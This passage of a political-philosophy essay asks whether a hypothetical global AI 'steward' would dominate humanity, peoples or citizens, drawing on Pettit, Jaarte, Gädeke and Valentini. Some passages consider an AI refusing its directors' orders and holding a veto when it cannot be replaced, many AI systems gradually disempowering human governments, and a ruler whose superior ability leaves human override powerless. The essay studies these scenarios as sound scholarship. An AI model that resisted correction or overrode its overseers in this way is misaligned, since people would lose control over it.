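Some critics think Pettit's approach to relations between peoples is too narrow, because he finds domination only where an identifiable agent imposes it, deliberately or through neglect. Much of what keeps a country poor or powerless doesn't fit that description. Buckinx, Trejo-Mathys and Waligore, in *Domination and Global Political Justice*, write that people may suffer structural oppression from the overlapping and possibly unintended effects of many agents' actions. *Republicanism and Structural Domination* (2021) argues, more radically, that institutions themselves dominate, as slavery dominates the slave and labour law dominates the worker.

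Pettit answers that structures matter because of what they allow agents to do. He uses "structural domination" to mean living under arrangements that make it easier for other agents to dominate you, and he adds that the best way to deal with those agents is often to start with the arrangements. Lovett supports him with a thought experiment, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A society's law permits slavery, but at first there are no slaves. Later some arrive, and later still their owners free them all. The law stays the same throughout, yet people seem to be dominated only in the middle period, when there are masters.

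This answer works well for slavery, where every slave has a master, but less well for a country whose government is afraid of investors. Ronzoni's corporation is an agent, so Pettit's theory can accommodate it. But a government usually has to worry about hundreds of investors, none of them large enough to matter alone. In *Capital Flight and Domination by Diffuse Collectives*, Jaarte gives the example of François Mitterrand's government, which took office in France in 1981 and reversed many of the progressive economic policies it had promised, largely because so much capital was leaving the country. Nobody had to organise the investors, and people who each move their own money aren't an agent in Pettit's sense, because they have no shared plan and no procedure for forming a common judgement.

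In Jaarte's example, Alice and Andy own chemical plants on opposite banks of a river, and Bart fishes downstream. Either plant's waste would be harmless alone, but the two together would poison the fish. Alice and Andy may not know of each other. Each tells Bart that the waste will go into the river unless he pays $1,000 a month to dispose of it, and he pays one of them. Neither Alice nor Andy alone could have forced him to pay, because he could have ignored the demand if the other plant had kept its waste out of the river. So on Pettit's account, no agent dominates Bart. But Jaarte points out that Bart would have exactly the same options if Alice and Andy had planned it together, and Pettit would agree that they dominated him in that case.

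Jaarte concludes that a diffuse collective, a set of people who behave alike without acting together, can dominate someone when its members share a propensity that amounts to uncontrolled interference with that person's basic liberties. He adds two restrictions. The members must share something the public can recognise, such as polluting or moving capital abroad, since otherwise Alice and Andy's customers would belong to the collective too. The power must also be one-sided. Everyone in a modern economy depends on strangers, but Jaarte doesn't count that as domination when the strangers depend on them equally.

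For diffuse collectives, Jaarte gives up the claim, which republicans usually insist on, that an agent can dominate by having a power it never uses. A diffuse collective has no power apart from how its members are actually disposed to behave, and if the mere possibility of their behaving badly were enough, countless imaginary crowds would dominate everyone. Jaarte therefore counts only propensities that people really have. A propensity to punish some policy closes off that policy even if nobody wants it, but a crowd with no such propensity dominates no one. He accepts that this kind of domination is part of what Berlin called negative unfreedom.

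Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, counts only agents that already have the power to interfere. This excludes hypothetical groups, and he treats the chance that one might form as a risk. But he allows that a loose group can dominate if its members know enough about one another. Suppose you walk into a café full of hostile racists. They have no leader and have agreed on nothing, but each knows that the others would back anyone who told you to leave. Together they dominate you, but they would not if none of them knew that the others would back them.

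### Whether an AI has the will for it

The steward can be a master in its own right only if it is an agent. Pettit, who wrote a book on group agency with Christian List, counts a system as an agent if it can bring about some goal fairly reliably as circumstances vary, guided by its representations of those circumstances. This definition doesn't require a body, and it can't require consciousness or feelings, because Pettit wants it to cover states and companies, which have neither. A steward that kept the world's emissions under a limit, and found a new way to do it after a war or a failed harvest, would fit the definition easily.

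Pettit also distinguishes agents that make plans from agents that only follow them. A local council makes plans when it works out how to deal with whatever dangers arise in the town. The lifesavers it hires for the beach follow a ready plan for each of a few emergencies, such as a swimmer with cramp. He thinks either kind of agent can dominate, and the lifesavers would do so if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

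The distinction helps with a case of Blunt's that resembles an AI steward. A legislator sets up an oppressive regime, programs a force of automatons to uphold it, ensures that nobody can reprogram them, and dies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, the dead man can't be the dominator because he no longer acts. Nor can the group that benefits, because it neither wrote the laws nor controls the machines. The automatons are supposedly too simple to be agents, so the only remaining candidate is the system itself. By Pettit's recent standard, however, an automaton that recognises a set of offences and has a response to each seems no simpler than a team of lifesavers. A steward, which makes plans for situations nobody foresaw, is an agent by any standard that would include the council.

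Pettit also holds that a dominator must be aware of its power, because someone who doesn't know they have the means to interfere isn't, strictly, able to. A steward could hardly run the world's trade without knowing that it could overrule a parliament, but it might not know what power it had over people's private lives. If engineers could build a steward that didn't know it could read people's letters or ruin their marriages, then on this view it wouldn't dominate them in those matters until it found out. This is an uncomfortable result for Pettit, since the steward's subjects could lose part of their freedom just because it had learned something. In answer to a critic, he grants that hidden power is likely to come to light, and says that until then domination is only a likely prospect.

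Sparrow wondered whether a machine that could never want to harm people would still be their master. Pettit's view of inner restraints partly answers this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he thinks an internal check reduces domination only if it makes the agent unable to interfere, as a deep-seated neurosis might. A steward that merely disapproved of interfering in family life would still have power over people there. It might not have that power if it were unable to interfere, in the way some people are unable to board an aeroplane. Engineers would have to determine whether training could produce such an incapacity in a capable planner and whether anyone could verify it.

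An AI steward's ability to talk makes it more like a master than a mute agent would be. Pettit's work on states contrasts mute agents, such as animals and simple robots, with agents that can speak for themselves. A state declares what it believes and intends, invites others to rely on its word, and exposes itself to complaint and sanction if it breaks that word. A tiger that roams through a village restricts what the villagers can do, but it can't give them permission to go to the well. The Roman slave lived by his master's permission, and a steward could give or refuse permission in plain language. It could also make promises and hear complaints.

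Nobody could penalize a global AI steward for breaking a promise. Its subjects could only remind it of what it had said, which would work only if it cared. Pettit's definition of domination does not require the dominator to be answerable in this way, and it would be strange if it did, since republicans have always feared the least answerable rulers most.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny doubts for a different reason that a machine could be a master in the sense that matters. In his view, discussed in Pettit's 2026 paper, the deepest complaint of slaves and subjects is about inferiority, and a natural person can be inferior only to another natural person. He calls it a kind of category mistake to rank an individual below a collective body. If he is right, ranking anyone below an AI is presumably a mistake too. People ruled by a machine might then have less to complain of than people ruled by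 a king, because none of them would stand above the rest. Pettit replies that a slave's more prominent complaint is about being at someone's mercy, and that the lower rank follows from that. Even Kolodny allows that living under an alien power that isn't a person may be objectionable. He and Pettit disagree about how serious that would be, but their disagreement doesn't affect how much power the steward has.

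### One ruler, a directed system, or many systems

In the simplest arrangement, a single AI agent holds final power and takes orders from no one, so the steward itself dominates. Its makers may have given it its values, much as Blunt's legislator wrote the laws, and if they did so without asking everyone else, they dominated them. Once the makers can no longer change or stop the steward, they are among its subjects. They don't rule through it, because it makes its own judgements about cases they never considered.

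If a company or a government directs the AI, however, the masters are human, and the AI is their instrument, as an army or a civil service is. Pettit treats a democratic state's acts as the acts of its people when the people control the state, because the state then acts as their agent. By the same reasoning, an AI's acts are those of the company or government that controls it. If a company's directors control the AI, a private body dominates every people on earth, including the one whose laws the company is supposed to obey. If a democracy's ministers control it, the country's own citizens may be free while everyone else lives under a foreign power, as the American colonists did under Parliament.

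The directors' control over the AI might not last, or might be less than it appears. If they can't follow its reasoning, they may approve whatever it recommends, and no one could tell from a record of approvals who is in charge. That depends on what the AI would do if they gave an order it thought was wrong. If it would obey, the directors rule, but if it would refuse and they couldn't replace it, it has at least a veto over them. It might also refuse some orders and carry out the rest, in which case people would be subject to both the AI and the directors, and neither could free them from the other.

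The hardest arrangement to judge is one with no central ruler. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe one route to it, in which no single system seizes power but people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems take over more of the work. Suppose thousands of systems manage investments, write news, draft laws and advise ministers, each for a different client. A government proposes a tax on automated firms. The investment systems move their clients' money abroad, the advisory systems predict a recession, and the government drops the tax even though nobody has overruled it.

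On Pettit's account, there may be no dominator here, only a structure that would help one if it appeared. That changes if the systems resemble the customers in the café. Many of them might be copies of one model, and each might be able to predict that the others would support it against a government. If so, they would be a team, and a team strong enough to override any parliament would amount to a steward. Such a steward could arise without anyone having built it or agreed to it.

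Jaarte would find domination even if the systems had no information about one another. They share a recognisable propensity to move money away from taxes, which blocks a policy that voters chose. Whether the systems or their clients are dominating depends on whether the clients could and would instruct the systems otherwise. If the clients are mostly rich, as shareholders are today, the case is a faster version of what happened to Mitterrand. But if everyone had such a system and about the same amount of money, power would no longer be one-sided, so no one would dominate anyone else, even though voters still couldn't have the tax they chose.

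A single benevolent steward dominates people because it could interfere if it chose. But on Jaarte's account, thousands of separate systems with no tendency to close off anything people might want to do would not dominate them, because the systems as a collective have no power in reserve. Each system might still dominate its own clients if they couldn't control or leave it. And someone who thinks institutions can dominate would say that the laws of property and contract, which gave the systems their place, now rule everyone.

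That last description applies the word "domination" to a world without a centre, but it loses much of what made domination objectionable in the Roman cases. The slave needed his master's permission to act and had to guess at his master's moods. Where there is no one to give permission, people seem to have lost control of their common affairs without acquiring a master. The loss could be just as great, but the remedy would be different. Ronzoni suggests that states could agree to limit the movement of capital, so that none of them had to fear losing it. Under a single steward, they could make such an agreement only with its permission. If there were only scattered systems, nobody could forbid the agreement, but ministers advised by those systems might never hear the case for it.

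## Whether humanity is a people that can be dominated

Even if the steward is a single agent with power over the whole world, it isn't obvious that it could dominate humanity as a collective. Demetrias had an assembly, and the American colonies had legislatures and later a Congress. Humanity has no parliament or treasury, and nobody speaks for it. The United Nations is an association of governments, and its General Assembly can mostly only make recommendations to them. The steward could overrule the parliaments of Norway and Peru without overruling any body that represents humanity, so there seem to be many persons and states for it to dominate but no collective.

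In environmental politics, too, people often talk about what humanity must do to protect the climate, but Arias Maldonado (2019), in *Humanity as a political subject in the Anthropocene*, sees no collective will to do it and no global government that could pass the laws. It isn't even settled which people such a government would answer to.

Collins, in *Abilities and Obligations*, explains more exactly what humanity lacks. In the sense she adopts, a group is an agent only if there is a commitment to reaching a consistent set of beliefs and preferences as a group. A company has such a commitment and humanity doesn't. She concludes that humanity can't make decisions and therefore can't have obligations, not even one to stop global warming. This makes the objection look strong, because republicans define domination as power over someone's choices, and a group that can't decide anything has no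 choices for a steward to control.

But Collins thinks a group that isn't an agent can still have abilities. A mob, for example, may be able to storm the US Capitol, though no rioter could do it alone. Similarly, humanity is able to make the earth uninhabitable, and would still be able to if one person stopped flying and another started cutting down trees. So a steward could take an ability from humanity even though humanity is not an agent. That alone isn't domination. A steward that kept the climate stable would remove humanity's ability to ruin it, but humanity never made a decision that the steward would be overruling.

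### A people that its ruler creates

Pettit defines a people as the individuals in a territory over whom a state exercises coercive rule, and in whose name it claims to speak and act. They needn't share a language, a religion or ancestors. A people exists if and only if it has a state, though the state can be as simple as a tribal authority. By this definition humanity is now divided into about two hundred peoples and is not itself a people.

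The definition has a consequence that Pettit doesn't draw, since he is writing about a world still divided into states. Suppose the steward enforced its decisions everywhere and announced that it acted in the name of all human beings. It would be doing roughly what makes a government a state, even if it left the schools and the local police to others, as federal governments do. Its subjects would therefore be a people, and an unfree one from the first day, because they would have no control over the government that spoke for them.

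Being ruled together may turn separate groups into one people, and something like this has happened under colonial rule. The Dutch governed islands whose inhabitants spoke hundreds of languages as one colony, and the movement that ended their rule in the 1940s claimed to speak for a single Indonesian people. If humanity became a people only under the steward's rule, it would have had no earlier collective freedom to lose, but it could still be dominated. A person born into slavery hasn't lost any freedom either, and republicans have never thought that this made such a person free.

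The argument depends on the steward claiming to speak for the people it rules, and this is a weakness. On this argument, a steward that gave the same orders to the same people without making that claim wouldn't make them a people. It would be strange if a ruler could avoid dominating humanity just by not claiming to speak for it.

The argument also fails to identify any victim beyond individual persons. For Pettit, a people acts through its state only if it controls the state. Humanity would not control the steward, so it would be a people but not an agent. Its unfreedom would be public domination, which citizens suffer. The unfree people that the steward created would therefore be some eight billion persons under one uncontrolled government.

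### Who belongs, and what they could do together

A definition that didn't depend on the ruler's words would be better. In *Can there be a global demos?*, List and Koenig-Archibugi (2009) offer one. They were writing about why global cooperation on greenhouse gases, refugees and infectious diseases is so hard. A common explanation was that the world lacked a demos, the body of people that democratic government needs. They thought earlier accounts of a demos had concentrated too much on who its members were, so they separate membership from performance, which is whether the members could decide and act together.

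There are two main criteria for membership in a people. Under the affectedness criterion, everyone a decision may affect should have a part in making it. Edward I of England invoked this idea in 1295, when he summoned bishops and abbots to Parliament with the Latin maxim that what touches all should be approved by all. For decisions about the climate, this criterion would include nearly everyone alive. Under the affectivity criterion, the members are people who share an identity and care about one another, which usually means a nation. The philosopher Will Kymlicka defends a view of this kind, on which people share a "community of fate" only if they want to share each other's fate.

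Either criterion could pick out different groups for different issues. The same person might belong to one demos for the government of London and another for fishing in the North Sea. When the two criteria pick out different groups for the same issue, people can try to widen their sympathies or to affect each other less, for instance by trading less. List and Koenig-Archibugi think affectedness gives good reason to consider all of humanity a possible demos for global issues, but they accept that others may reasonably disagree.

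Neither criterion guarantees that the members could govern themselves. After the American invasion of 2003, there was good reason for Iraq's population to decide its future together, but at first it was too divided to do so. List and Koenig-Archibugi therefore add a condition about performance. They define a demos as a population with the right membership that could be organised democratically to function as a state-like group agent. "Democratically" means, at a minimum, that members have equal standing, can take part, can learn about the issues and control the agenda. The state needn't exist already, or ever come to exist. A population has the capacity if it would govern itself in this way under some feasible circumstances that people could reach from where they are now. The European Union's population has moved closer to having this capacity since integration began, while Yugoslavia's population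 lost it as the country broke up.

In practice the capacity has two requirements. One is external coherence, which means the question of what the group wants must have an answer. List and Koenig-Archibugi imagine a world split into three equal groups with the following views on cutting greenhouse gases.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many Europeans | all countries cut | only rich countries cut | nobody cuts |
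| Some of the world's poor | only rich countries cut | nobody cuts | all countries cut |
| Climate sceptics | nobody cuts | all countries cut | only rich countries cut |

Suppose two-thirds of the world prefers cuts by all countries to cuts by rich countries alone, two-thirds prefers cuts by rich countries alone to no cuts, and two-thirds prefers no cuts to cuts by all countries. Whatever a world assembly chose, two-thirds would prefer another option. A steward that imposed any of the three policies could not be overriding the will of the majority, because the majority would have no consistent will.

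The other requirement is internal cohesion. Suppose the second group grows to 52 per cent of the world and the others shrink to 24 per cent each. The majority now has a consistent view, that of the second group, but people are as divided as before. List and Koenig-Archibugi think the members of a demos need to agree on a few fundamentals and on what their dispute is about. For example, everyone might place the policies on a line from less action to more, and like each policy less the further it lies from their favourite. The economist Duncan Black proved that when preferences have this shape, majority preferences can't form a cycle, and the favourite of the person in the middle beats or ties with every other option.

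The three groups don't fit on any such line, because the policy in the middle can't be anyone's last choice, and each policy is some group's last choice. List and Koenig-Archibugi suggest measuring cohesion by the largest share of the population whose preferences do fit on one line. Any two of the three equal groups fit, so the share is two-thirds. After the second group grows, the share rises to 76 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind or come to understand anyone else better. The measure is clearly rough, and List and Koenig-Archibugi themselves compare it to a simple diagnostic test for a complicated illness.

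Circular majorities may not be a serious danger. If people held every possible ranking in equal numbers, circular majorities would become more likely as the number of voters and options grew. But people don't, and even a small departure from that pattern can make them much rarer. Researchers have found few circular majorities in real opinions, though List and Koenig-Archibugi knew of no study that had looked for them across borders.

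Their most concrete evidence that the world could become more cohesive is the founding of the International Criminal Court. Governments discussing the court in the 1990s initially fell into three camps. One wanted a strong, independent court, and preferred a court under the UN Security Council to a weak one. A second wanted a weak court or none, and feared a court under the Council most, because the great powers could use it against weaker states. A third wanted the Council in charge, and preferred a weak court to a strong one that might prosecute its soldiers. If they had voted at that stage, each proposal might have lost to another. Years of conferences followed, in which hundreds of campaigning organisations took part and offered legal advice to small delegations. In July 1998, governments voted 120 to 7, with 21 abstentions, to create a strong court.

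Scholars who have examined the negotiations give much of the credit to persuasion, since supporters of a strong court made little use of threats or rewards. But the support came mostly from governments that had not taken a clear position earlier, rather than from converted opponents, and the United States and China voted against. The camps' second and third choices are partly guesswork. List and Koenig-Archibugi also treat governments' positions as a stand-in for their populations' views, which they admit is questionable. The case is decent evidence that governments can reach agreement about one court through discussion, but much weaker evidence that eight billion people could govern trade or technology together.

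### Whether anyone can dominate an unused capacity

Even if humanity has the capacity to govern itself, the steward could ensure that it never does. If having a capacity requires that people could actually reach the circumstances in which they would use it, a strong enough steward would destroy the capacity, and the demos with it. Its power would then leave no demos for it to dominate. List and Koenig-Archibugi can avoid this result, because they also write that a population is a demos when nothing in its own nature prevents self-government, even if other barriers remain. The steward would be one of those other barriers, so humanity would still be a demos, just as a pianist in a prison cell still has the ability to play.

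But humanity has never used this capacity, and a critic may doubt that anyone can dominate a group through a capacity the group has never used. Gädeke faced a similar problem with dictatorships. Pettit had argued that the international order should protect a state from domination only if it represents its people. A natural defence is that when a powerful neighbour controls a dictatorship, it dominates only the dictator and his ministers, because the population wasn't making the decisions anyway.

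Her answer starts from what it means to dominate a group. She thinks a group's judgements are more than the sum of its members' judgements, but she doesn't think the group has a mind separate from its members. Suppose three ministers agree to build a dam if a drought is likely and the dam is affordable. The first accepts both points. The second expects a drought but thinks the dam too expensive, and the third thinks it affordable but expects no drought. Two of the three expect a drought and two think the dam affordable, but two are against building it. To act consistently, the ministers must revise one of their joint conclusions, and they may end up with a position that most of them reject.

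For Gädeke, to dominate a group is to dominate its members in this shared activity of reasoning and deciding. An orchestra can choose to perform Mahler's Fifth Symphony, which no violinist can choose to do alone. A patron who could cancel the concert at will would have power over the violinist as a member of the orchestra, even if the patron had no power over her at home. People can therefore plan their own lives with confidence and still be at someone's mercy in what they do together, as people in the steward's world are.

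The subjects of a dictatorship may take no part in any joint decision, but Gädeke argues that they keep the power to take over the institutions that rule them and constitute themselves as a self-governing people. She calls this their constitutive power. In her example, a brutal dictator rules a small country under the control of a much stronger neighbour. Young guerrillas overthrow him and set out to found a free state, but they can do so only if the neighbour is pleased with it or doesn't care. The neighbour therefore dominated the people in their constitutive power even before the revolution, when they weren't using that power.

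The argument is convincing for dictatorships, because people can be prevented from doing something they have never tried to do. But Gädeke counts a collection of people as a potential group agent only if they share an institutional framework that is itself a group agent, though it doesn't yet fully include them all. A dictator's subjects share a state that they can't simply leave. Human beings today share treaties, markets and the United Nations, but none of these is a state over all of them. Her argument therefore doesn't show that humanity is already a potential group agent with a constitutive power to lose.

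The steward would change this by putting everyone under one system of rule that nobody could leave and that acted as an agent. If the steward and the officials who carried out its rulings counted as a shared institution in Gädeke's sense, they would make humanity a potential self-governing people while preventing it from becoming an actual one. The argument from Pettit's definition had a similar result, but this one rests on the steward's power, so the steward couldn't avoid this conclusion by choosing its words carefully. However, this extends an argument about states, and Gädeke doesn't make the extension.

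One could also argue that humanity had a constitutive power before the steward. If Collins is right that an unorganised group can have abilities, humanity may have been able to found a common government, something no person could do alone and people could have done in many ways. The steward would then have taken control of a power that humanity already had. How much that power was worth depends on how realistic a common government was.

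### Four ways of denying a global demos

Sceptics about world democracy often rely on the slogan "no global demos, no global democracy". In *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?*, the political theorist Valentini finds four claims in the slogan and accepts only one.

The slogan may mean that global democracy is undesirable because no decision applies to everyone in the world. Valentini rejects this because border controls use force to restrict where every person on earth can go, and climate policy affects everyone's interests. Another theorist, Thomas Christiano, objects that equal votes would be unfair because people have unequal stakes in such matters. The inhabitants of the Maldives, for example, have far more to lose from rising seas than the British do. Valentini answers that people could have a say in proportion to their stakes. Read this way, the slogan would be even less plausible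 under the steward, since everyone would live under the same decisions about war, trade and technology.

To say that humanity isn't a people may mean that global democracy is infeasible now, which is the claim Valentini accepts. She imagines a democratic world body for the climate that votes to make polluters pay and orders the United States to take in millions of refugees from countries flooded by rising seas. She thinks such a vote is almost inconceivable, and expects the United States would refuse to comply anyway. The peoples of the world don't trust each other enough or share enough principles.

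On a third reading, global democracy will never be feasible. Some sceptics think people can't feel solidarity with the whole world. Valentini doubts that democracy needs much solidarity, and points out that an unemployed Spaniard may feel closer to an unemployed American than to a Spanish banker. Others think that humanity is too diverse, or that voters couldn't follow politics on such a scale. She answers that India and Canada are stable democracies with very diverse populations, and that political parties already spare voters much of the work. Members of the European Parliament tend to vote with their party rather than their country. This doesn't prove that a democracy of eight billion people would work, but she only needs to show that nobody has ruled it out.

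The fourth reading is that the world could reach global democracy only at too high a moral cost. Valentini builds this argument from remarks by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. If a demos always forms in a struggle against a central despotic power, a global demos would first need a global despot, and nobody should want that. She replies that peoples might instead come together out of a shared fear of nuclear war, or make the existing institutions of trade and finance democratic one by one.

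If Valentini is right, humanity is not yet a demos but may become one. The steward would then have power over whether humanity ever becomes able to govern itself. Similarly, a guardian who could permanently prevent a child from learning to read would have serious power over the child's future, even though the child can't read yet.

The steward might help a demos to form. It could end the wars that make peoples distrust each other, translate their arguments and keep them well informed. Peoples might also unite against the steward, as Indonesians did against Dutch rule, although a kind ruler would give them less reason to unite than a cruel one. In either case, humanity could become fit to govern itself after the steward had removed its chance to do so.

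### Many peoples that govern together

Some republicans don't want a global demos. Ronzoni thinks citizens can control a republic only if it is fairly small and cohesive and they watch it closely, which would be very hard in a state of eight billion people. But republics can't protect themselves from mobile capital or climate change on their own. She therefore favours a "demoicracy", a term from debates about the European Union for a union of peoples "who govern together, but not as one". The member peoples make common rules to protect each other's freedom, and each remains a separate demos.

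On this view the steward's victims are the world's peoples, and "humanity" is just a name for all of them together. Each people would lose control of its own policy on war, climate, trade and technology, and together they would lose the chance to govern those matters by agreement. Ronzoni also holds that whoever dominates a polity thereby dominates its citizens, so individuals would have a complaint too.

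*Democratizing Global ‘Bodies Politic’* supports a plural arrangement for a different reason. It argues that the boundaries of a democratic unit should depend on what its institutions have the power to do, as well as on which population makes the decisions. There might then be several global democratic bodies with different tasks, and the steward would have replaced all of them.

The demoicratic view doesn't require humanity to have a common will, which is a great advantage. It has more trouble accounting for people who live under dictators, because a union of democratic peoples has no obvious place for them. It would be odd if the steward dominated the Danes but not the North Koreans. Gädeke's argument fills this gap, since the steward would have power over the North Koreans' ability to found a free state even though they have never had one.

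### Four possible victims

To compare the possible victims, suppose a few governments want to cool the earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, and the steward forbids it.

| Possible victim | What the charge amounts to | What the ban overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity as an agent | The steward can overrule humanity's decisions. | Nothing, because humanity has decided nothing. |
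| Humanity as a potential demos | The steward controls whether humanity can ever govern itself. | No decision yet, only one that people might have made together later. |
| All peoples separately | The steward can overrule each people's government. | The policy of the governments that wanted to spray. |
| All individuals | The steward could interfere in anyone's life, and nobody shares in controlling it. | No private choice, only each citizen's share in a government's policy. |

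The charge that the steward dominates humanity as a collective agent fails, at least initially, because no such agent currently exists. It could become true if people first set up a democratic world government and the steward then took power over it.

The claim that the steward dominates individuals is the easiest to defend, because nobody doubts that individuals exist or that the steward could interfere with them. But cooling the planet, like disarming the world's states, was never one person's decision to make, so an individual's complaint about a ban on cooling has to be about her share in a decision that some larger group could have made.

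The existing peoples are better candidates for domination, because they have governments with policies that the steward overrules. But spraying would change the weather everywhere, so, like burning coal without limit, it falls outside the sovereign liberties that Pettit would protect. The governments that wanted to spray can therefore object only that they had no part in deciding whether anyone should, a decision that the peoples could properly have made only together. The governments that opposed spraying can make the same objection, even though they got the result they wanted.

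Once the charge that the steward dominates peoples includes their joint decisions, it covers most of what anyone could want from a charge that it dominates humanity. The two charges differ mainly in what would remedy the domination. If the victims are peoples, the steward could hand the decision on spraying to an assembly of their governments. If the victim is a potential demos, people would also have to be free to create a government in which they voted as individuals, which would matter to a citizen of a country with a bad government. But this second charge is less certain, because it depends on a capacity that humanity may not acquire for a long time, if ever. Someone who says that the steward dominates humanity can rely on the charge about peoples and needn't believe that humanity has a will of its own.

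### Foreign hegemon or home-grown despot

The steward resembles a foreign hegemon if its victims are the existing peoples, and a domestic despot if its victim is humanity as one people. Both descriptions fit the facts. The steward is an outsider everywhere because it belongs to no people, but humans built it, and it has no homeland whose interests it might put first. The better description may also change over time. Someone born two centuries later, when national parliaments had little left to decide, might see the steward simply as their government.

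The choice between the two descriptions doesn't settle whether people are free, since Pettit thinks that colonial governments and local despots both dominate their subjects, even when they are benevolent.

The two descriptions suggest different demands. A colony usually asks for independence. A despot's subjects want a constitution or a new ruler, and they usually keep the state. Peoples who saw the steward as a hegemon would try to regain their own powers. People who saw it as humanity's government would try to bring it under common control, and might regard a return to two hundred separate states as a step backwards.

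Either demand may be hopeless if the steward's power comes from its abilities. Republicans usually respond to a dominating institution by narrowing its mandate, changing who oversees it or replacing its officials. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that this remedy "loses its target" when the source of domination is the gap in ability between the rulers and the ruled. A central bank can be independent without dominating anyone partly because legislators can, and sometimes do, change its mandate. A legal right to override a superintelligent ruler would be worth little if nobody could use it in practice, as would a declaration of independence that nobody could defend.

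The difference between a hegemon and a despot would matter again if the steward withdrew or broke down. Peoples that had kept their own ministries, armies and habits of negotiation would be in the position of colonies after an empire leaves, which is often dangerous but familiar. If the steward had governed humanity as one people for a century, the old states might no longer be able to take over its work, and no human world government would exist to do so.

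## Whether it is wrong to dominate a people that is treated well

A steward that dominates the world's peoples doesn't necessarily wrong anyone. A state has no feelings and no life of its own, so it is hard to see why its subjection should matter in itself. Its people have both, but we have supposed that they are prosperous and that nobody bothers them. Unless someone has a complaint, saying that the steward dominates them only describes its power.

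### How outside power reaches the citizen

Pettit thinks the complaint belongs to the citizens. In his 2016 article, he grants that the importance of a corporate body's freedom, unlike that of a person's, is not obvious. He then derives it from the importance of a person's freedom, in roughly these steps.

1. Every person has reason to want freedom from other people's uncontrolled power, whatever else she wants, because without it she must keep checking whether her plans will displease someone powerful.
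2. A state interferes constantly with its citizens, by taxing them, regulating their work and punishing them. They remain free only if they share control over how it does so.
3. An outside power that can override a state's decisions limits the laws and policies open to that state, and the state has not accepted the limits, as it would have under a treaty.
4. To that extent the citizens no longer control their state, because the outsider has part of the control.
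5. The state's laws then carry the outsider's power into the citizens' lives.
6. Therefore the citizens live under a power they don't control, however good their own constitution is.

Suppose a parliament votes to protect a steel town from cheap imports, but the steward's trade rules forbid it. The steelworks closes. A worker who loses her job can vote against the government, join the opposition or stand for parliament, but none of this will reopen the steelworks, because whoever wins the election will be bound by the same rules.

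Pettit's argument does not require the state itself to suffer. He considers whether there is anything bad in the domination of a corporate body as such and writes, "for the record, I do not think there is". He holds the same position in his 2026 reply to Niko Kolodny, where he accepts Kolodny's view that domination matters only when its victims are natural persons, and says he is happy to assume that the domination of a collective matters because of what it does to the members. So his argument works whether or not humanity is a people. It would need fewer steps if the steward ruled everyone directly, with no states in between.

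According to Pettit's reply, domination is clearly objectionable only when it threatens someone's basic liberties, the choices people need to flourish in their society, such as speaking, moving house, associating with others and making contracts. A critic could say that a tariff rule restricts none of these. But Pettit also holds that the law has to define the basic liberties. Freedom of occupation means little until statutes and courts have settled which occupations there are and on what terms people may enter them. The steward's rules on trade and technology would settle much of this, both for the steelworker and for an engineer who wants to build a machine the steward has banned.

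The argument is weaker when applied to a ban on war. If the steward stops two states from fighting, it is hard to name a basic liberty that this puts at risk, and most people's liberties become safer. A citizen could still object that the steward has an unused power over her private life, but that objection doesn't depend on anything the steward does to her state.

### One share in eight billion

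Even if the steelworker used to share control over public decisions, her share may have been so small that she would not miss it. If humanity governed itself as one body, each person would have about one eight-billionth of the control. It seems odd to call someone a slave because she has lost a share that small.

The size of each person's share of political power seems to matter little. The philosopher Anna Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, imagines that in 2011 France had overthrown Muammar Qaddafi, annexed Libya, governed it justly and given every Libyan the same votes and rights as the French. Each Libyan would then vote alongside 72 million others, instead of the 6 million in an independent democratic Libya. She thinks the annexation would be wrong, but not because each Libyan's vote would count for less, since one person's power to change a result is tiny in any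 large democracy.

How tiny depends on what one assumes about the other voters. If each of the N others tosses a coin to decide between yes and no, the chance of an exact tie, which one more vote would break, is about √(2/(πN)). If instead every possible count of yes votes, from none to all, is equally likely, the chance is 1/(N + 1), because only one of the N + 1 possible counts is a tie.

| Other voters | Chance of breaking a tie if all toss coins | Chance if every count is equally likely |
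|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 1 in 3,100 | 1 in 6 million |
| 72 million | 1 in 10,600 | 1 in 72 million |
| 8 billion | 1 in 112,000 | 1 in 8 billion |

The coin-tossing figures look better, but they are very sensitive to small biases. If each of eight billion voters had even a 51% chance of voting yes, a tie would be practically impossible.

The steward might increase a person's influence. It could read eight billion letters with care, and a good argument in the steelworker's letter might change a trade rule. Few members of a human parliament could promise her that. If the loss is a loss of influence, many people under the steward may have lost nothing.

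But the same reasoning applies to national democracies. India has nearly a billion registered voters. Anyone who thinks a share that small is worthless should also think that an Indian citizen would lose almost nothing if a kind despot cancelled all future elections. Some people who side with Carter would accept that conclusion. Those who reject it must explain what a voter has besides a minute chance of changing the result.

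One answer is that domination denies people equal status. Swiss women couldn't vote in federal elections until 1971. Each woman's vote had almost no chance of deciding anything, but being denied it had marked women as people whose opinions didn't count. Stilz reports several versions of this idea. Charles Beitz thinks citizens have an interest in public recognition as equals, and Jeremy Waldron thinks each person has a claim to be treated as a distinct intelligence, with a view of justice worth considering.

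But the Swiss law marked women as inferior to men, whereas the steward excludes everyone. Valentini's *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism* quotes Ronald Dworkin's remark that in totalitarian dictatorships "private citizens have equal political power: none". The steward's subjects would be equal in the same way, with no first-class citizens to rank below. Waldron's version of the argument is a little stronger, because the steward treats everybody's view of justice as only advice. But it does consider that advice, perhaps more seriously than most voters consider one another's views.

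A better answer to the dilution objection is that people share control as a team, rather than each holding a small quantity of it. In Pettit's 2026 paper, citizens control the state together by each playing a part in elections, protests and lawsuits, expecting others to play theirs. He borrows a comparison with drivers, who together prevent collisions by following the rules of the road. One driver contributes almost nothing to road safety but gets the full benefit of it. Similarly, a citizen contributes very little to the control of her government but is protected by all of it. She stands to lose that protection, so it is a mistake to calculate her loss by dividing her contribution by eight billion.

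This disposes of the arithmetic, but it doesn't answer Carter, who would still doubt that people need protection from a dependably kind steward.

Someone might also argue that people under the steward keep shared control, since it presumably relies on many of them to carry out its rulings. In the sixteenth century, Étienne de La Boétie argued that a people could bring down a tyrant if they simply stopped obeying. Pettit calls this a fallacy. People can sustain a regime together, each expecting the rest to pay their taxes and obey the law, without having any plan to withdraw their support together.

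### Having no human superior

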